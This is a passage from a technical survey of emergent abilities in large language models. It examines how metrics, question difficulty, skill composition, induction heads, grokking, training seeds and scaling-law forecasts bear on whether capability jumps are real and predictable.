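An average that stays at the guessing level can hide changes on individual questions. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) looked for such changes in 56 open models from families including Llama, Pythia and Qwen. They tested MMLU and five BIG-Bench tasks, all multiple-choice and with known jumps.

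Their metric measures how far the model favours the right option over the others. They divided the probability of the right option by the total probability of all the listed options, subtracted the result from 1, squared the difference, and reversed the sign so that a higher score is better. They then sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty, using each question's average score across all the models below the point where accuracy takes off. They picked that point by eye.

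As models grew, performance on the hardest questions first fell and then rose. On the easiest questions it rose, fell and rose again, with the second rise starting at about the point where overall accuracy began to rise sharply. Before that point, losses on easy questions roughly cancelled gains on hard ones. For example, four models of increasing size might give the right option probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.50 on easy questions, and 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40 on hard ones. The average stays at 0.25 for the first three models and jumps to 0.45 for the fourth, even though the probabilities on both kinds of question change at every step.

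Three tasks without jumps, including HellaSwag, did not have this pattern. Some of the six tasks with jumps fit it better than others. On a task about analogies, for example, the easiest questions had not started to improve again before overall accuracy jumped.

For the hard questions, Wu and Lo suggest that medium-sized models do a distractor task, an easier one hidden in the question, instead of the intended task. One MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right option is "cold to hot without external energy", but small models gave it an average probability of only 0.18. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question had no "doesn't". However, ignoring the negation does not explain why they also gave 0.29 to "cold to hot ever".

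For the easy questions, they point to double descent, in which a growing network first overfits its training data and later generalises better. This explanation is less convincing for language models because they usually underfit their training text during pre-training, as Du and colleagues note.

The sorting itself may explain part of the pattern. One of the "easiest" MMLU questions asks roughly how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models assigned the right answer (90 percent) an average probability of 0.44, which may reflect knowledge or a bias toward option A. When models' answers are guesses, sorting questions by those results puts the lucky guesses in the easy group and the unlucky ones in the hard group. Larger models that spread their probability more evenly will then seem to get worse at the easy questions and better at the hard ones, even if they have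 gained no knowledge. Wu and Lo list 12 sample questions with the probabilities from three sizes of Pythia, and in all 12 the billion-parameter model spreads its probability more evenly than the 160-million-parameter one.

Luck alone cannot explain the near-zero accuracy that Wu and Lo found in the hardest groups of questions. If 30 models guessed independently, they would still get about 11 percent of the hardest tenth right, so the models must share many of their mistakes. Misleading questions or a shared preference for certain option letters could cause this. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the results of another would remove the effect of lucky guesses.

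Wu and Lo's overall results also depend on how one measures the probability of the correct option. The table compares three tasks under accuracy, the metric described above, and a version of that metric that uses the raw probability without dividing by the total probability of the listed options.

| Task | Compute where accuracy takes off | Accuracy | Right option relative to the others | Raw probability of the right option |
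|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3 × 10²² FLOPs | Jump | Jump | Jump |
| Arithmetic | 6 × 10²² FLOPs | Jump | Jump | Gradual |
| Persian question answering | 2 × 10²³ FLOPs | Jump | Gradual | Gradual |

The two continuous metrics can disagree because a model may learn to give one of the listed answers before it learns which of them is right. Suppose the four options have a total probability of 0.04 in a small model and 0.80 in a larger one. If both models divide that probability equally among the options, the raw probability of the right one rises from 0.01 to 0.20, but its share of the total stays at a quarter. The gradual rise in raw probability on arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that the models were gradually learning to pick the right answer. The smooth result for Persian question answering better supports Schaeffer and colleagues, because it holds even when the metric compares the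 right option with the others.

The jump on MMLU is the hardest to attribute to the choice of metric. It remains under all three metrics in Wu and Lo's data, and under both of Du's continuous metrics in models trained on different text.

### Written answers

Fewer studies have rescored tasks that require a written answer. Wei points to a BIG-Bench task involving the phonetic alphabet, where the loss departs sharply from its earlier trend. Exact match cannot have caused this, because the loss is not all-or-nothing. On a task with modified arithmetic, the loss was somewhat smoother than the score.

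Berti and colleagues say jumps remain under partial-credit metrics on the same two tasks, on questions about the periodic table, and on translation from French to English. But a metric can give partial credit and still exaggerate a gradual gain. The translation result uses BLEU, which combines the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in a reference translation. If each word were right independently with probability p, BLEU would be roughly p^2.5, so doubling p from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise BLEU almost sixfold, from 0.05 to 0.28. A jump in BLEU is therefore compatible with Schaeffer's explanation, which covers all strongly nonlinear metrics.

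Wei also answers the objection that a logarithmic axis for model size creates the jumps. He replotted the arithmetic scores on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition also rise fastest in about that range. They gain 0.1 percentage points per billion parameters up to 6.7 billion, 1.2 points from there to 13 billion, and 0.4 points after that. The logarithmic axis exaggerates the later rise, but the bend at 6.7 billion parameters also appears on a linear axis.

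Wei's other example is tasks where scores fall over several model sizes before rising sharply. He doubts that any change of metric would make such curves smooth. His doubt is reasonable for exact match, because if the chance of getting each token right only rises, the chance of getting all of them right can't fall. But multiple-choice accuracy can fall even as the right option becomes more probable, because a wrong option can overtake it.

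### Cut-offs and large collections of models

The number of jumps in BIG-Bench also depends on the cut-off. Schaeffer and colleagues treated a result as possibly emergent if its emergence score, the range of the scores divided by the median step between them, was above 100. Berti and colleagues consider this too strict and suggest that values between 20 and 100 might also qualify. In their example, four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. Most readers would call this a jump, but its emergence score is 8.5, below even the lower cut-off of 20. The per-token accuracies implied by GPT-3's three-digit sums have an emergence score of about 25, so the lower cut-off would count them as a possible jump.

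Berti's group also objects to how Schaeffer's group plotted the results of its enlarged arithmetic tests. The vertical axis is logarithmic, which makes the rise from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look modest. A logarithmic axis is sensible for checking whether small models score above zero, but it does not make the later gain smaller. Berti's group also points out that Schaeffer's group matched its mathematical model to the results only by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests.

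Evidence from large collections of models seems to favour gradual improvement. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed leaderboard scores for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the 12, not even on MMLU. This does not necessarily contradict Du's result. Sun and Wang related scores to the number of parameters, and models of the same size can have very different losses because their developers trained them on different amounts of text. If each family crosses its threshold at a different size, a curve through all of them will rise gradually.

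Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. They cite Du's study and Wu and Lo's. Tung-Yu Wu also worked on Wu and Lo's study, so their conclusion is not fully independent. They consider it an open question which of the remaining jumps reflect real changes inside the models.

Controlled training data allows a cleaner test. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and measured how many of the facts their models learned. Learning began abruptly at a certain model size, and also at a certain share of biographies in the mixture. Below that share, models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Both transitions also appeared in the loss on held-out text,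 which should change smoothly if Schaeffer's explanation is right.

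## What inside a model could cause an abrupt gain?

Researchers use the word "jump" for two different graphs. One plots a single model's score against the amount of text it has processed, and the score rises suddenly partway through training. The other plots the scores of several finished models against their size or training compute, and the larger models score far higher. Wei and colleagues defined emergence by comparing finished models, but most studies of what happens inside a model follow one small model during training, which takes much less compute.

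A jump during training does not imply a jump across model sizes. Suppose every model in a family acquires a skill after about 5 billion tokens. If the developer trains all of them on 300 billion tokens, every finished model has the skill, and a plot of the skill against model size is flat. The plot would show a jump only if the smaller models needed more than 300 billion tokens to learn the skill, or could not learn it at all.

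### How abrupt parts can give a smooth whole

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for how a smooth loss and sudden abilities can exist together. They make three assumptions:

- Predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
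- The frequencies with which text requires the quanta follow a power law.

A simple case shows how these assumptions produce a smooth curve. Suppose each token requires exactly one skill, and the kth most common skill matters for a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of all tokens. That is a half for the first skill, a sixth for the second and a twelfth for the third. Each fraction equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so in the sum over all skills after the nth, everything cancels except 1/(n + 1). If the loss is b on tokens whose skill the model lacks and a on all others, a model with the first n skills has an average loss of

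L = a + (b − a)/(n + 1)

A model with 9 skills leaves a tenth of the tokens uncovered, one with 99 skills leaves a hundredth, and one with 999 leaves a thousandth. The reducible loss therefore follows an almost straight line on log-log axes, although the model acquires each skill all at once. Learning the 100th skill lowers the reducible loss by only 1 percent, but the score on a test of that skill alone goes from complete failure to complete success.

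Michaud and colleagues allow any power law in which the frequency of the kth skill is proportional to k^(−(α + 1)). Replacing the sum with an integral gives a reducible loss proportional to n^(−α). The example above is close to α = 1. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the model size N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). For data, they assume that a model learns a skill after seeing a fixed number of examples of it. Learning rare skills therefore takes a lot of text, and the reducible loss falls more slowly, as D^(−α/(α + 1)).

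In this account, a benchmark score jumps if the skills the benchmark requires are close together in the order that models learn them, and rises gradually if they are far apart. TriviaQA tests knowledge of many unrelated facts, some common and some rare, so its score should rise steadily, as it did for GPT-3.

### Evidence for and against separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each input was a string of zeros and ones. One part identified the subtask, and the network had to report whether the number of ones in three particular positions of the other part was odd or even. The average loss fell roughly as a power law, while the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. This happened during training, across networks of 10 to 500 neurons, and across training sets of different sizes,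 so the experiment shows both kinds of jump. But it shows only that the explanation can work, because the researchers built separate skills into the data.

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on about 10 million individual tokens of real text. On some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at a particular model size. On most, it improved at several sizes. They call the first group monogenic, by analogy with traits that depend on a single gene, and the second polygenic. They suggest that many skills each lower the loss on a polygenic token a little. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a gradual curve could always be the sum of many small steps. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sudden drops might be noise, because they had only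 one training run per size.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to identify individual skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways. One group consisted of continuations of number sequences. When the groups were ranked by size, their sizes fell as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 implied by the models' loss curve. They estimated the uncertainty to be at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with any α between about 0.04 and 0.44. That range includes both Kaplan's 0.076 and Hoffmann's 0.34, although these would describe very different distributions of skills.

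The predicted relation between the exponents for size and data is a stricter test. Hoffmann's published α of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, fairly close to the fitted 0.28. Besiroglu's corrected α of 0.35 implies 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. It compares the quantization model with a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. That model predicts equal exponents for size and training steps, which agrees better with published scaling laws, but the paper does not claim that it fully describes scaling.

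A smooth scaling law does not by itself show that skills have power-law frequencies. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points, joined at random by about 50,000 links. The loss fell as a power law in both model size and data, even though neither the network nor the walks contained a power law. The quantization model may still be right about language, but the smooth curve it was designed to explain can also arise in another way.

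### Breakthroughs hidden in the average loss

If many abrupt changes add up to a smooth curve, decomposing the curve should reveal them. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) does this for single training runs, so its results apply only to jumps during training.

They separate the loss in two ways. The first is by example, because a group of examples that depend on the same skill should improve at the same time. This is not enough if an example needs several skills, so they also separate the loss by direction. Each training update moves the model's parameters through a space with as many dimensions as there are parameters. For a small update, the change in the loss on one example is approximately

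change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction)

Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the directions in which the loss surface curves most and add a correction for the curvature. They then sum the changes over time to get a separate loss curve for each example in each direction, and group examples whose curves have similar shapes.

In a small model learning to add two three-digit numbers, grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position, such as units and hundreds. Grouping the curves for individual directions also picked out the sums that require carrying. Carrying can therefore be a separate skill, at least in a small model, which is relevant to GPT-3 because its wrong answers often involved a failure to carry. The method also found interpretable groups in a model trained on English text.

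The evidence that models learn separate skills is stronger than the evidence that they learn them abruptly. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where improvement accelerates most, and call it hidden if that point comes after the overall loss curve has flattened. But almost any curve has a point of greatest acceleration, even a gradual one. The criterion identifies when the model improved on a group of examples, but judging how suddenly it improved requires inspecting the curves.

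### Induction heads

The best-studied jump in language models involves induction heads, a type of attention head. Attention heads let a transformer use information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and then "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely.

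Copying a token that came after "Mrs" earlier in the text takes two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The head in the later layer uses these records to find the token and copies it. A standard transformer with only one layer cannot do this.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve predictions, by comparing the loss at the 50th token of a passage with the loss at the 500th. At first the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower. Induction heads formed between about 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens. In the same period, the difference in loss rose to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training.

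The change is large enough to appear as a bump in the overall training loss, where the curve briefly steepens and then flattens again. This is unusual, because a gain in a single skill rarely shows in the average loss. The models also got worse at predicting some tokens. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, they got better at completing repeated uses of "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley".

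Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the gain. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They did not run the removal experiment on their largest models, for which they had only about 15 snapshots of training. For those models, the evidence is mainly that induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves.

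*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a similar jump on a simpler task. A small network had to label an item using examples in its input. It first learned to guess between the two labels in the input instead of all five possible labels, which corresponds to a fall in loss from about 1.61 to 0.69. Then the loss suddenly dropped almost to zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99 percent.

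These jumps happen during training and do not carry over to comparisons of model size. In Olsson and colleagues' experiments, finished models with more than one layer had about the same in-context learning score, whatever their size. The only jump across architectures was between one layer and two. GPT-3's models all had far more than two layers and processed 300 billion tokens, about 60 times as many as the transition took. The formation of induction heads therefore cannot explain why the 13-billion-parameter model could do some three-digit sums and the 6.7-billion-parameter model almost none.

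### Do emergent abilities reduce to in-context learning?

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that few-shot tests of finished models mix up the ability to do a task with the ability to work out what to do from the examples in the prompt. If only larger models are good at using examples, they will appear to gain many separate abilities when they have gained only one.

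To separate in-context learning from emergent abilities, Lu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments that varied the model, the task and the prompt. They compared prompts with and without solved examples, and models with and without instruction tuning. They treat instruction tuning as a confounder because it may let a model use in-context learning even when the prompt contains no examples. Without instruction tuning or examples, models showed emergence on only two of 14 tasks that earlier work had described as emergent. Lu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning accounts for most of the reported abilities.

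Comparing results with and without examples or instruction tuning can show that a jump depends on them, but it is less suited to showing that a model lacks an ability without them. A model that has only learned to continue text may fail because it doesn't recognise a question as something to answer, or because it answers in the wrong form. Solved examples remove these problems, but they may also teach the model how to do the task, and the comparison does not distinguish between the two effects.

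The claim also leaves the original question unanswered. Wei and colleagues measured most of their tasks with few-shot prompts, so an ability that depends on examples still meets their definition. Even if in-context learning explains the jumps, we still need to know why larger models can use examples of arithmetic that smaller models cannot. General in-context learning, as Olsson and colleagues measured it, doesn't explain this difference because it hardly varied with model size. They warn that getting better at predicting later tokens is not the same as learning a specific task from a few examples. The two may depend on model size in different ways.

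Lu and colleagues' explanation would still make the survey weaker evidence that larger models will keep acquiring new and unrelated abilities, because its dozens of jumps would share one cause instead of having separate ones.

### Grokking

Grokking is a delayed jump in performance that occurs when a network memorises its training examples and much later learns a rule that also works for new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. This works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs, or passes through those pairs, and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs until around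 epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the trained network uses. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes a rotation. For each possible answer c, the network computes a score that is approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The cosine is largest when c is the right answer. The network uses five values of k. With only one, some wrong answer would score 99.8 percent of the maximum. Different values of k give high scores to different wrong answers, so the right answer has a clearly higher total when the network adds the terms.

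Knowing the method allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for traces of it in earlier versions of the network. They used two measures. Restricted loss keeps only the parts of the output that belong to the five values of k, and so measures how well the rule works by itself. Excluded loss removes those parts and measures performance on the training pairs, so it rises when the network comes to depend on the rule instead of memory. Together the measures divide training into three phases:

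| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Internal measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | High | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling |

The network thus builds the rule gradually over thousands of epochs, and the test results improve only when it discards what it had memorised. Weight decay favours the rule over memorisation because the rule needs smaller parameters. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok.

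This result complicates the argument about metrics, because test loss is continuous yet stayed high for most of the time that the rule was forming. A measure of the internal mechanism revealed the progress, but a smoother score for the model's answers would not have. Nanda and colleagues could define that measure only after studying the finished network, however, and they could not predict when the test loss would drop.

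Grokking is a jump during training, and the conditions that delay it are unusual for language models. The network went through a small dataset thousands of times, while developers normally train language models on most of their text a few times at most. With enough training pairs, test performance no longer lagged behind training performance, although both losses still fell sharply. The experiment shows that gradual internal change can produce sudden success, but it is not evidence that the jumps between GPT-3's sizes have the same cause.

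### Tasks that need several skills

Composition of skills could more directly cause a jump across model sizes. If a task needs several independent skills at once, the chance of success is the product of the chances for each skill, just as the chance of an exact match is the product of the chances for each token.

The table shows an invented example in which three skills each improve steadily. The last column assumes a four-option test on which the model puts all its probability on the right answer if all three skills work and otherwise splits it evenly among the options.

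| Parameters | Understands the question | Knows the facts | Reasons correctly | All three | Average probability of the right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30% | 40% | 5% | 0.6% | 25% |
| 10 billion | 70% | 55% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
| 100 billion | 95% | 70% | 55% | 37% | 52% |
| 1 trillion | 99% | 80% | 85% | 67% | 75% |

Between the two smallest models, understanding improves by 40 percentage points, but the probability of choosing the right option hardly rises. The other skills still fail too often, and the weakest one limits the result. A researcher who looked only at the last column would see scores near chance, then a rapid rise.

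The last column is a continuous metric, and each question needs only a one-token answer. Composition can therefore produce curves like those Du and colleagues found for MMLU, where the average probability of the right option also stayed at the guessing level before it rose. This can happen even if none of the skills appears suddenly. If the skills do appear suddenly, as in the quantization model, the task becomes possible when the language model learns the last of them.

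How skills combine therefore matters as much as how a model learns each one. In Michaud and colleagues' account of polygenic tokens, each skill the model learns lowers the loss a little, so the curve is smoother when a token depends on many skills. When a task requires all the skills together, each additional required skill delays success. Most next-token predictions may be closer to the first case and multi-step problems to the second, which would help explain why the average loss is smooth even if some test scores are not. To test this for a particular benchmark, researchers would have to measure the component skills separately, including those a solver uses without writing anything down.

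### Luck in training

Plots of emergent abilities usually show one training run per model size. A number called the seed determines each run's random starting parameters and the random order in which it processes text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the apparent jumps might depend on the seed. They compared models of different sizes, so their results apply directly to emergence as Wei and colleagues define it.

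In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They used 200 seeds for each model size, varying either the number of layers or their width. At many sizes, the results were bimodal. Some runs learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others failed, and few fell in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

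Suppose that 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent of training runs succeed at four increasing model sizes, and that a successful run scores 90 percent and a failed one 2 percent. The average scores then rise steadily, from 11 to 28, 55 and 81 percent. A researcher who trains only one model of each size won't see these averages. About 71 percent of the time, the smaller models will all fail and the larger ones will all succeed, so the scores will show a single jump. The jump would be real for those models, but the size at which it appears would depend partly on luck.

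Random variation could also explain some curves that fall before they rise. Jason Wei cited such curves as evidence against the metric explanation. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found a range of model sizes in which the average score fell as models grew, because fewer runs succeeded, while the average among successful runs kept rising.

The two clusters found with exact-match scoring remained under a continuous measure, which took the highest loss on any token of the right answer to each sum and averaged it over the test. Part of the change was still abrupt. Successful runs on the longer numbers appeared suddenly at three layers or at two heads per layer, and no model with fewer could handle those numbers. This minimum size was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded.

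Hundreds of full training runs would be too expensive for large models, so Zhao and colleagues started from trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 10 percent MMLU questions, the smaller model's runs split into one cluster near zero and another at 25 percent or above, while the larger model's runs all scored around 25 percent or higher. The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU, but not in the loss on the training text.

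This supports the general idea, but it concerns a different jump from the one Du and colleagues measured. Runs that scored near zero had not learned to answer with one of the four options, and many runs in the upper cluster were only guessing among the four. The experiment shows that seeds can determine whether a model learns the answer format. It is much weaker evidence about the rise from guessing to knowledge, or about models with every layer trained from the start.

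In a third experiment, small models trained from scratch on artificial English sentences had to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which is to move the main auxiliary verb, and a simpler rule based on word order. With three layers, most runs scored around 70 percent on sentences that distinguish the rules, applying neither consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent, with most runs scoring 100 percent and some scoring zero. Changing the training text had a sharper effect. When the share of sentences that favour the correct rule reached 10 percent, even the average over 80 seeds jumped from near zero to about 80 percent. Gradual changes in the odds of success therefore do not explain every jump.

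Nobody has trained GPT-3 or PaLM often enough to know how much their thresholds depend on the seed. Du and colleagues' results suggest that the seed has a limited effect on MMLU, because their models scored nearly the same at equal loss, whatever their size. Those scores should have differed more if success depended mainly on the seed. But only three of their runs got past the threshold, too few to rule out the kind of variation that Zhao and colleagues found with 80 or 200 runs.

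## Can an emergent ability be predicted from smaller models?

A sudden jump in ability can be predictable, and even a gradual improvement can be unexpected. Wei and colleagues, however, treated emergent abilities as both absent in small models and impossible to predict from those models' scores.

The earlier formula for a ten-token answer gives an exact-match score of e^(−10(c/N)^a), where c is 1 billion and a is 0.5. Models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters score 0.005 percent and 4 percent. The negative logarithms of these scores are 10 and 3.16, so a tenfold increase in size divides the negative logarithm by 3.16. At 100 billion parameters it is therefore 1, which corresponds to a score of 37 percent. This forecast is exact even though the score seems to jump, but it requires distinguishing 0.005 percent from zero, and the same formula must hold at every size.

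Suppose four models of increasing size score 50, 46, 42 and 48 percent. The score never changes by more than six points from one model to the next, but a straight line through the first three scores predicts 38 percent for the fourth. That prediction is ten points too low, and it shows a fall when the score actually rises.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

Forecasters often work in two steps. They fit a scaling law to small training runs and use it to predict the loss of a larger model. Then they fit a second curve that relates loss to the task score and read off the score at the predicted loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give one form of this second curve, which Gadre and colleagues had used:

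score = a × e^(cx) + b

Here x measures how badly the model predicts held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Other groups measure how badly the model predicts the task's answers instead of general text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a version by Bhagia and colleagues that predicts task loss from compute, then accuracy from that loss.

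An error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted task score. Besiroglu and colleagues' two fits of the Chinchilla formula predict losses of 1.97 and 2.01 for the best model at Gopher's compute budget. If a task score rises by 2 points for every 0.01 nats the loss falls, that gap becomes 8 points. Random seeds add further noise. According to MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, this noise limits the best achievable error of a scaling-law estimate to about 4 percent, but estimates with errors of up to 20 percent are still useful for decisions.

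The second step has a more basic problem with emergent abilities. If every available model scores at chance, the data can't show whether the ability will appear in a slightly larger model or only in a much larger one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that instruction tuning and similar training can shift task scores without any change in pre-training compute, so even a good curve may not apply to the finished model.

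Krajewski and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue for predicting accuracy directly from training compute, without using the loss. In their experiments, the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law in compute when the number of tokens per parameter is fixed. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy at up to 6.7 times the training budget of the smaller runs. They report that direct prediction is simpler and more accurate than the two-step method.

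### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to forecast a large model's abilities before its training finished. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data by fitting a power law with an irreducible loss term to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very close to the actual loss.

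OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a test that asks a model to write short Python functions. A problem's pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. OpenAI fitted

average of −ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute C, where α and k are positive constants. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training ended, using only information from before the run. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Four of the other groups came out almost as well, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

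These forecasts cover an impressive range, but they provide little evidence about emergence. The formula applies only to problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI supposed that the same law holds for the other problems, but had no way to measure it.

The average logarithm also differs from the usual HumanEval score. Two problems with pass rates of 90 and 10 percent have the same average logarithm as two with 30 percent each, although the first pair's average pass rate is 50 percent and the second's is 30 percent. GPT-4 solved 67.0 percent of the whole test, and the report contains no forecast of that figure. The report also omits the model's size and training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

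OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in this task, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90 percent chance of winning $10 and a 10 percent chance of losing $20 gains $7 on average, so it was worth taking even if the person lost. But in all the solved examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose. A model can therefore match these examples by looking only at the outcome, and will then answer the test question wrongly.

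The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, selected this task because it fit that pattern. GPT-4 reversed the trend. The smaller models' scores had fallen clearly with size rather than staying at chance, and extending that trend would have given the wrong prediction for GPT-4.

### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast

Koyejo and Schaeffer returned to prediction a year after their paper on metrics. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces each step in calculating a multiple-choice score. The tester converts the log-probability of the right option to a probability, then divides it by the total probability of all the listed options to get the right option's share. The answer counts as correct if this share is the largest.

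The first two quantities depend only on the right option, but the last two also depend on the wrong ones. The table compares two models on one question with four options. Each model's probabilities add up to less than 1 because the model gives some probability to other tokens.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.20, 0.06, 0.06 |
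| Loss on the right option | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Share of the right option | 40% | 20% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

Even a perfect forecast of the loss on the right option would not distinguish these models. The right option's share of the probability among the answer options is also not enough to determine whether a model answers correctly. If that share is 40 percent, the model is right when each of three wrong options has 20 percent, but wrong when one of them has 50 percent.

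Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters using five families of open models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the score at each stage. On ARC Challenge, a set of science exam questions, the log-probability of the right option had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions, but the right option's share of the probability across all options did so for only 40 percent. The percentage was lower still for accuracy. The Brier score, a continuous metric, correlated with compute about as strongly as the share did, so it did not restore the correlation lost by comparing the right option with the wrong ones.

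The figure for accuracy is low partly because accuracy on a question has only two values, right and wrong. If only one of eight models answers a question correctly, and it is the one trained with the most compute, the rank correlation with compute is just 0.58, even though the results contain no noise. But this cannot explain the larger drop, from 90 to 40 percent, which happens while the scores are still continuous.

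The group argues that such fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes accuracy only if one of them was competing with the right answer. It suggests forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. It is unclear whether anyone can do this accurately, because the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right one. Averaging over many tests may help more. The group cites Gadre and colleagues' finding that trends are clearer across dozens of benchmarks than on a single task.

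### Sampling until the model succeeds

On tasks with written answers, a forecaster can look for rare successes that ordinary tests miss. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed PassUntil, which has the model attempt a problem until it succeeds or reaches a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the first success comes on attempt 5,000, the estimated success rate is 0.02 percent.

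Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and the other on code and general text. The models had 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and were trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers assumed that the success rate follows e^(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters. They fitted this formula to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the success rate of the largest model. The table compares fitting one curve per test with fitting one per problem. For problems that the models couldn't solve even with massive sampling, they used the loss on the right answer to help estimate the success rate.

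| Task | Series | Actual success rate | Single curve | Curve for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | First | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval | Second | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | Second | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | Second | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The group emphasises the first row, where the prediction is off by 0.05 percent of the actual value. The error is 19 percent for Emoji Movie, a task that researchers often cite as an example of emergence.

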